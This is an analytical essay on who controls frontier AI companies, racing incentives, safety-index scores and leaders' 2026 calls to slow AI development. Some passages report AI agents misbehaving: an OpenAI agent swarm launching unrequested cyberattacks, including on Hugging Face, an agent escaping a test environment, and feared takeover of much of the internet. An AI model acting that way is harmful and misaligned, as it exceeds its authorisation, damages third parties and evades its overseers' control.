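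Fee and colleagues also object to the statistical test that made manager effects look so significant. Companies' policies tend to drift slowly, so any five-year period may look different from the years around it, whoever is in charge, and that drift can show up in the test as a manager's style. Bertrand and Schoar had tried to guard against this by averaging each manager's years at a company into a single figure, and got similar results. In *Revisiting managerial “style”*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) tried to replicate the original study and asked whether the method could ever show that managers don't matter, since a test that finds an effect in any data would not be evidence of one.

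A leader with unusual power may still have an effect. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact* argues that a chief executive's opinions should affect results more directly when one person makes the decisions, because nobody else moderates the extreme ones. It found that share returns varied more at companies with powerful chief executives. These companies did no better or worse on average, but more of them did very well or very badly.

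### Who can overrule whom

The legal power of AI leaders varies a lot.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who could dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody without Zuckerberg's consent |
| SpaceX | Musk | Nobody without Musk's consent |
| DeepSeek | Liang | Nobody without Liang's consent |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | The board, with Page and Brin's support |
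| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | The board |
| Anthropic | A trust chooses most; the founders usually decide the rest | The board |

Zuckerberg has about 60% of Meta's votes but only about 13% of its shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, whose fund owned Meta shares, published a letter urging him to limit spending on the "metaverse", a set of virtual worlds, to $5 billion a year. Zuckerberg cut thousands of jobs, but Meta's metaverse division lost $16 billion in 2023, up from about $14 billion in 2022. At an ordinary company, shareholders could have tried to replace the board. If Zuckerberg were equally determined to release a dangerous AI model, Meta's directors could advise against it, but he could replace them.

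Musk has similar power. Before SpaceX merged with xAI and went public, he held about 42% of its shares and almost 79% of the votes. Regulators, courts and lenders can still restrain controlling founders, but other shareholders generally can't.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has much less independence. DeepMind's founders wanted protection from commercial pressure when Google bought the laboratory in 2014, and they later negotiated for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had failed, and Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could therefore overrule even Hassabis, who won a Nobel Prize while running the laboratory.

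Since a restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and remove OpenAI's directors. It held about 26% of the shares at the time, slightly less than Microsoft. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Altman has no founder control, so on paper he is one of the easiest AI leaders to dismiss. However, the foundation and the company began with nearly identical boards, so the foundation is not much of an outside check.

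### Anthropic's founders and its trust

In an unusual arrangement, Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single Class F share, which belongs to a company they jointly own, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The share disappears once the jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Dario and Daniela Amodei need at least two of the other founders for a majority.

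The Long-Term Benefit Trust, by contrast, can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Lichtenberg reports that four of the trust's five seats were filled in October 2026, by the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and the former central banker Ben Bernanke. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the arrangement as a way to keep the company's governance in line with its mission.

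In principle, the trust could replace directors until it had a board willing to dismiss Amodei, but that would be a slow way to stop a release planned for the following week. The trust can't order the company to delay a model. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

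A vacancy on the board can also weaken the trust. In October 2026 the board had three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by shareholders and one seat that the trust had yet to fill. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that under the rules in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So Amodei could have won a vote on a model's release even if all three of the trust's directors opposed him. He presumably couldn't have broken a tie over his own dismissal.

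The founders may also be able to overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2023 or later) objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule it if the employees join them. Employees have their own class of shares, which carries votes on only a few matters.

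Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The board has a safety and risk committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names its members as Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, two of the directors chosen by the trust. But Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that nominates directors. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors ask whether the power to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. No public dispute has yet shown whether it would.

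### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's board did use its power to dismiss its chief executive, but the decision was later reversed. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. At the time, a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's business, and investors had no vote on who ran it. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who resigned from the company the same day.

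The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his replacement. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

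The staff's threat worked largely because Microsoft made it believable by offering them jobs and computers. Without that offer, 700 people would have had to find new employers separately. The staff also had money at stake, since OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Their letter is therefore poor evidence that they trusted Altman's judgement about danger.

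The episode is also an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a reckless leader. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also gave staff little explanation, and a board that could point to a specific, frightening test result might win more support. But directors at other companies now know that they could lose the company and their own seats if they dismiss a popular leader.

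### Whether researchers hold the power

*Researchers United?*, a Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist from around the start of Donald Trump's second term, argues that people pay too much attention to the heads of AI companies and too little to the researchers, who are scarce and in demand. One expert told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. That number had grown, but the best researchers could still earn $5 million or more a year. An AI company that loses its best researchers can't quickly train replacements.

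Employees have sometimes used this power against their leaders. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. The Brookings commentary suggests that researchers could go further by asking for a seat on the board or a formal role in deciding how companies test models. Researchers may also change their minds more easily than leaders because they have less pride invested in the company's plans.

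The commentary concedes that a single employee may be unable to stop a release, and that leaders control the budgets for training. Companies can also replace people who resign over safety, often with others who have similar ideas. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded his team, and he took a similar job at Anthropic.

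Moves like Leike's could widen the differences between companies. If worried researchers leave a careless company for a careful one, the careless company loses the people most likely to object. Its staff's views on risk will then grow closer to its leader's each year, even if nobody changes their mind.

If researchers do hold much of the power, their traits matter too. They are probably younger than the leaders on average, so the argument about youth may apply better to them. But a decision that needs hundreds of people depends on what they have in common, not on one person's unusual taste for risk. Most researchers are also far less wealthy than the founders and have more reason to fear losing a job or unsold shares.

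Researchers' power over the company may not last. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. If the plan works, Anthropic will need its researchers less, and their threats to resign will have less influence.

### Why rivals trade safety for speed

Competition also limits leaders. The best-known model of this is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams race to build a very powerful AI, and only the first to finish matters. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. If it wins, the chance of disaster is 1 − s. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins.

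A team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more differences in ability matter relative to cutting corners. Every team gets 0 from a disaster and 1 from winning safely. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it hates losing. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

A team running alone would choose perfect safety, since it has nobody to beat. With n teams that don't know anyone's ability, including their own, cutting safety by a small amount d raises a team's chance of winning by about d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the benefit of cutting is about s × e × d/μ. The cost is d × 1/n, because the extra danger matters only if the team wins, which it does one time in n. The teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

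s = μ / (n × e)

or at perfect safety if the formula gives more than 1.

| Teams (n) | Differences in ability (μ) | Dislike of losing (e) | Safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |

Nobody in the model enjoys risk, but a person who would accept no danger without rivals accepts a 50% chance of disaster when competing against one hated rival and an 80% chance when competing against four.

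Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. If each team learns its own ability but not its rival's, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% (second row of the table). A team that knows it is weak takes more safety risks, so a strong team has to worry that a weaker rival will beat it by doing so.

If everyone knows everything, the highest safety level the leading team can choose is its lead divided by the rival's e. Any higher level would give the rival enough reason to overtake it by taking an even bigger risk. With a lead of 0.3, the leading team can choose a safety level of 0.6 if the rival's e is 0.5, but only 0.3 if it is 1. The leading company's caution therefore depends partly on the personality of someone at the rival company.

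### How a cautious leader can look reckless

We can change the model slightly to cover a leader who cares only about preventing a disaster, not about winning, so e is 0. Suppose μ is 1 and a careless rival has fixed its safety at 0.2, giving an 80% chance of disaster if the rival wins.

| The leader's choice | Chance that the leader wins | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Drop out | 0% | 20% |
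| Perfect safety (1) | 2% | 21.6% |
| Safety of 0.53 | 22% | 27.4% |

The last row is the leader's best choice. A perfectly safe leader would move so slowly that the careless rival would nearly always win. So even a leader with no ambition and no taste for danger would knowingly build a system with a 47% chance of causing a disaster. An outsider who saw only that number would probably call the leader reckless.

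The level of safety a leader chooses here depends mostly on what that leader believes about the rival. Two leaders with e at 0 who trusted each other would both choose perfect safety. If each wrongly believed that the other had chosen 0.2, they would both choose 0.53, and the chance of disaster would be 47% instead of zero. Jacob Coxon described this kind of reasoning at Anthropic, where he said staff believed that nobody else would act responsibly. Their belief could be correct, but a leader who wants to win for other reasons has a motive to think badly of rivals.

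Some of the pressure is stronger in the model than in reality. Real companies can release many models, lose a round and recover, and customers may avoid a product that leaks their data or deletes their files. Some safety work also makes a model more useful, so it doesn't always slow a company down. And governments can punish companies that cut corners. Even so, Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will slow the development of frontier models only as part of an industry-wide effort.

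Leaders probably have more freedom when they decide whether to join the race. In the model, adding a third team that hates losing as much as the first two makes every team less careful, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google with AI. Amodei and his colleagues later left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk started xAI. Each new company may have been more careful than the ones its founders distrusted, but it also added a competitor to the race.

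## Whether company conduct tracks its leaders' age and wealth

Frontier AI companies differ a lot in how carefully they handle risk, but those differences don't follow their leaders' ages or fortunes. Sam Altman and Liang Wenfeng are about the same age, yet outside reviewers gave OpenAI nearly five times DeepSeek's safety score. Comparing so few companies can't settle much, so it also helps to follow the same leaders over time. Several of them became far richer in 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, their companies weakened some safety promises, and some of the leaders then began to call for limits on AI.

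### Seven companies side by side

The most detailed comparison is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index grades nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. The table shows the six whose leaders appear throughout the debate, plus Mistral, a French company led by Arthur Mensch. A safety framework is a document in which a company says which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do about them.

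| Company | Leader and age | Main form of wealth | Grade and score | Safety framework | Safety staff or spending in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, 43 | Anthropic shares | C+ (2.66) | Published, mostly in force | Names teams, no headcount |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, 41 | Investments outside OpenAI | C (2.28) | Published, partly in force | Names teams; its foundation has promised $1 billion in a year, partly for AI safety |
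| Google | Sundar Pichai, 54 | Alphabet shares and cash | C (2.01) | Published, fully in force | No headcount |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, 42 | Meta shares | D+ (1.32) | Published, mostly in force | Names teams, no headcount |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk, 55 | Tesla and SpaceX shares | F (0.65) | Published | No evidence of a meaningful safety team |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, about 41 | DeepSeek shares | F (0.47) | None | None |
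| Mistral | Arthur Mensch, 34 | Mistral shares | F (0.33) | None | None |

The descriptions of what is in force are the companies' own, from a survey that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. Google described its framework most favorably, but the reviewers preferred Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

The correlation between the leader's age and the company's score across the seven companies is 0.18, which would mean that older leaders run slightly safer companies, but excluding Mistral reverses it to −0.17. Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg and Liang are all in their early forties, yet their companies' scores run from 0.47 to 2.66, most of the range for the seven companies.

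The evidence for a link with wealth is a little stronger than for age, but still weak. Among the first six leaders in the table, the rank correlation between fortune and company score is −0.6, so companies with richer leaders tend to score worse. But a correlation at least that strong would turn up about a quarter of the time if wealth and scores were unrelated. Adding the seventh leader, Mensch, brings the correlation close to zero, because he is probably among the least wealthy and his company has the lowest score.

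The companies' rankings don't track the form of their leaders' wealth either. Amodei and Liang each hold nearly all of their wealth in the company they run, yet Anthropic ranked first and DeepSeek second to last.

### How the reviewers score safety

Seven outside experts read the same evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Each expert gives letter grades in the areas they know and decides which indicators matter most. The Future of Life Institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages the six area scores.

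Existential safety, the area closest to extinction risk, therefore counts for only a sixth of the score, the same as information sharing. The top grade on existential safety was a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI got, and DeepSeek got an F. Much of the ranking reflects how open a company is, since the gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek is twice as wide on information sharing, where Anthropic got a B+ and DeepSeek a D-.

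The institute admits that it can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one, or check whether companies' statements are true. It has little information about how well companies protect their models from theft, and its method may undervalue a careful culture that produces few documents. Answering the institute's survey is one of the indicators, so xAI may have lost marks for not responding.

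Another indicator is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Because the measure of conduct already includes some of the leaders' attitudes, it is harder to test whether those attitudes affect conduct. The reviewers include Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who have both publicly accused the industry of recklessness, though they graded all the companies from the same evidence.

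The reviewers' comments on frameworks may be more useful than the scores, because they describe how much freedom leaders keep. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure linking a breached danger threshold to a decision about release. All three companies' frameworks therefore leave leaders considerable freedom to act on their own attitudes to risk.

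Spending would be a better measure of how much a company is willing to give up for safety, but companies rarely disclose it. Of the nine companies, only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a headcount, reporting at least ten technical staff who work on the safety of current products. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's parent, has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of that within a year. It has not said how much will go to AI resilience, and the money does not come from the budget for developing models.

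Anthropic has gone further in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power and oversees its AI agents. If its competitors did the same, outsiders could compare companies' conduct rather than their statements about themselves. But companies have a commercial reason to keep the details secret. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

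### What seven companies can't show

Even with perfect measurements, a correlation across only seven companies must be stronger than about 0.75 to pass the usual significance test, which random data would pass only 5% of the time. Few personal traits predict anything that well. If the true correlation between a leader's age and company safety were 0.3, a study of seven companies would detect it about one time in ten. A researcher would need about 85 companies for an 80% chance of detecting it. A chain of several modest correlations can produce an overall correlation of just 0.045, which would take about 3,900 companies to detect with the same probability.

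Patterns unrelated to leaders' age or wealth are also easy to find. The three companies with the lowest scores, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023. If scores were random, the three newest companies would take the bottom three places one time in 35. A plausible explanation is that new companies have had less time to write policies and hire people to test models. But Anthropic, which started in 2021, scores higher than Google and Meta, which are much older.

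Scores follow a similar pattern when companies are grouped by founder control. The companies that Zuckerberg, Musk and Liang control score lower than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in all six areas. That fits the idea that a leader's attitude matters most where nobody can overrule it. However, the index also grades a company's legal structure, so part of the pattern comes from how the index is scored. Any particular three of the six companies would also take the bottom three places by chance one time in 20, and a chance match becomes more likely as more traits are checked.

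Founding purpose could also explain the ranking. People who were already worried about powerful AI founded OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, while Meta began as a social network and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. But Musk had the same worries when he founded xAI, which scored an F, so founding purpose doesn't fully explain the ranking.

A company's business model also affects its score on the index. DeepSeek and Mistral publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run and modify a model. One of the index's indicators covers whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company that publishes its weights can hardly do well on that indicator, however cautious its leader is.

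### Richer leaders and weaker promises

Following one leader over time removes some of these problems, because the person's upbringing, personality and founding purpose stay the same. Forbes estimated that Amodei and the other Anthropic founders were each worth about $1.2 billion in the spring of 2025, and by November 2026 each fortune was about twenty times larger. If wealth made leaders careless, Anthropic should have become less careful over that period.

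Anthropic became less cautious in one respect. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, it promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0, from early 2026, replaced this with a promise to consider pausing, on conditions that depend partly on what competitors do. One reviewer for the index wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

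But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their pledges to pause (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The leaders of these four companies have very different fortunes, so the companies probably made the same change because they faced the same competition. Several acknowledged that competition by making their promises depend on what their rivals do.

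The Future of Life Institute's own grades barely reflect this retreat. The first columns of grades below come from its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Framework, December 2025 | Framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
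| xAI | D | F | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |

Anthropic's grade for its framework rose even though the company had dropped its firmest promise. The reviewers liked the new version's detail, including its provisions for outside review. OpenAI's fall to a C may mean very little, because its score of 2.28 is just below 2.3, the score for a C+. The institute also added indicators on military work and safety incidents between the two editions, which may explain some of the changes in grades.

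### The calls to slow down

From June 2026, several leaders and companies appeared to move in the opposite direction. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without human help. The company supported a pause, but only if "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). The same week, OpenAI said that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

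Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons, and both concern how dangerous he thinks AI is, not how much danger he will accept. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked it to attack, including the company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

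He had not supported a pause in 2023 because, he said, the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones, so the extra time would have been of little use. He now thought that even one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: letting outside evaluators work inside each company, coordinating among democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

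In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could let AI improve itself. He still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He also rejected the comparison of AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he believes that careful developers can make the danger very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Amodei believes this, his decision to keep building AI is stronger evidence of his confidence in his own company than of his willingness to take risks.

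On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

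They suggested measuring AI by its perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's results on a version of this measure and offered to work on shared measures. But he warned that perplexity ignores the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code through trial and reward. A limit based on perplexity could therefore push companies to put more effort into that stage, and they could also game the measure.

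The people making these proposals differ widely in wealth. Amodei, Kaplan and Brockman are each several times richer than Altman. Musk, who is much richer than any of them and more than a decade older than most, also responded favorably to Amodei's September essay.

Their employees had spoken out first. In July, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed a letter saying that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). New evidence of danger could have changed the minds of both leaders and employees at about the same time. Pressure from staff could also have changed the leaders' public positions. Neither explanation depends on the leaders' age or wealth.

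### Whether the leaders mean it

Sceptics think the calls to slow down are mostly talk. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of the June proposal that Amodei probably "wants to keep going full speed ahead". Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its stock market listing when Amodei called for slowing. If every company slows by the same amount, the leading company stays in front. Amodei said one advantage of coordination was that it would give companies more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

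Anthropic and OpenAI both went on to release stronger models in November, which supports the sceptics to some extent. The releases don't contradict Amodei, who had said that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress. But a promise that allows a company to carry on much as before is poor evidence that its leader has become more cautious.

The companies' best reply is that a company slowing down alone would achieve little. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would mostly let whoever kept going take the lead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Models of AI races support this when the rivals are careless. The argument is also convenient for the companies, because nobody can test whether a leader would stop until the conditions for stopping are met. The Future of Life Institute found that the proposals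 for a pause up to June didn't say what would trigger or end it, and that no company had offered to pause first.

OpenAI has since shown that a company can stop on its own for a while. It says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large, and it may have needed the time to repair its security. Even so, stopping work is a bigger sacrifice than publishing an essay, so the pause is better evidence of caution than the November proposal. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators is stronger evidence than the proposal but weaker than the pause, because it exposes the company to embarrassment but doesn't oblige it to train or release fewer models.

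Amodei's wealth gives him a reason to stay silent as well as a reason to speak. His warning came two months before a listing worth billions of dollars to him, and it could have scared investors. It could also have impressed them by suggesting that the company's technology was powerful. The timing therefore doesn't show whether he spoke for financial gain or despite the financial risk.

### New leaders and a new father

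Researchers could learn more from events that change who leads an AI unit or that change a leader's personal life. Alexandr Wang took over Meta's AI work in mid-2025, when he was 28 and already a billionaire. Meta's grade later rose from a D to a D+ and its rank from sixth to fourth, the opposite of what the argument about young, rich leaders predicts. But both grades date from after Wang arrived, so they don't compare Meta before and after the change. Zuckerberg was also in charge throughout, and new laws in Europe and some American states were pushing companies to publish more about safety.

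Google DeepMind may provide a clearer comparison, because Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Demis Hassabis as its head two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The next edition will be the first to cover the laboratory under Kavukcuoglu. The comparison won't show much about age, because the two men are probably only a few years apart. The laboratory's earlier delays and departures could also explain any difference.

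xAI offers the reverse case, in which the leader stayed and the company's grade fell from a D to an F. Musk was only about half a year older. His growing fortune might have made him more careless, but xAI had also stopped answering the institute's survey. The fall shows how much a company's grade can move in a few months without a change of leader.

Altman became a father in early 2025. That April, OpenAI revised its safety framework to let itself relax some requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. In 2026 the company paused its most advanced training, and Altman called for limits on superintelligence. People could cite these events both for and against the idea that parents are more careful.

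Fatherhood looks less important when OpenAI is compared with other companies. Meta and Google also weakened their promises, although Zuckerberg and Pichai had become parents years earlier. In 2026, Amodei reached a position similar to Altman's, citing accelerating technology and a security incident rather than a change in his family. He called for slowing down even though he had personal reasons to want faster progress, including his father's death and his own early-stage cancer, which he survived.

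Researchers would need many leaders who became parents at different times, as in the Danish study of fathers, to separate the effect of a birth from everything else that happened to OpenAI. Only about a dozen people lead frontier companies, and most of those with children had them before their companies were making such decisions.
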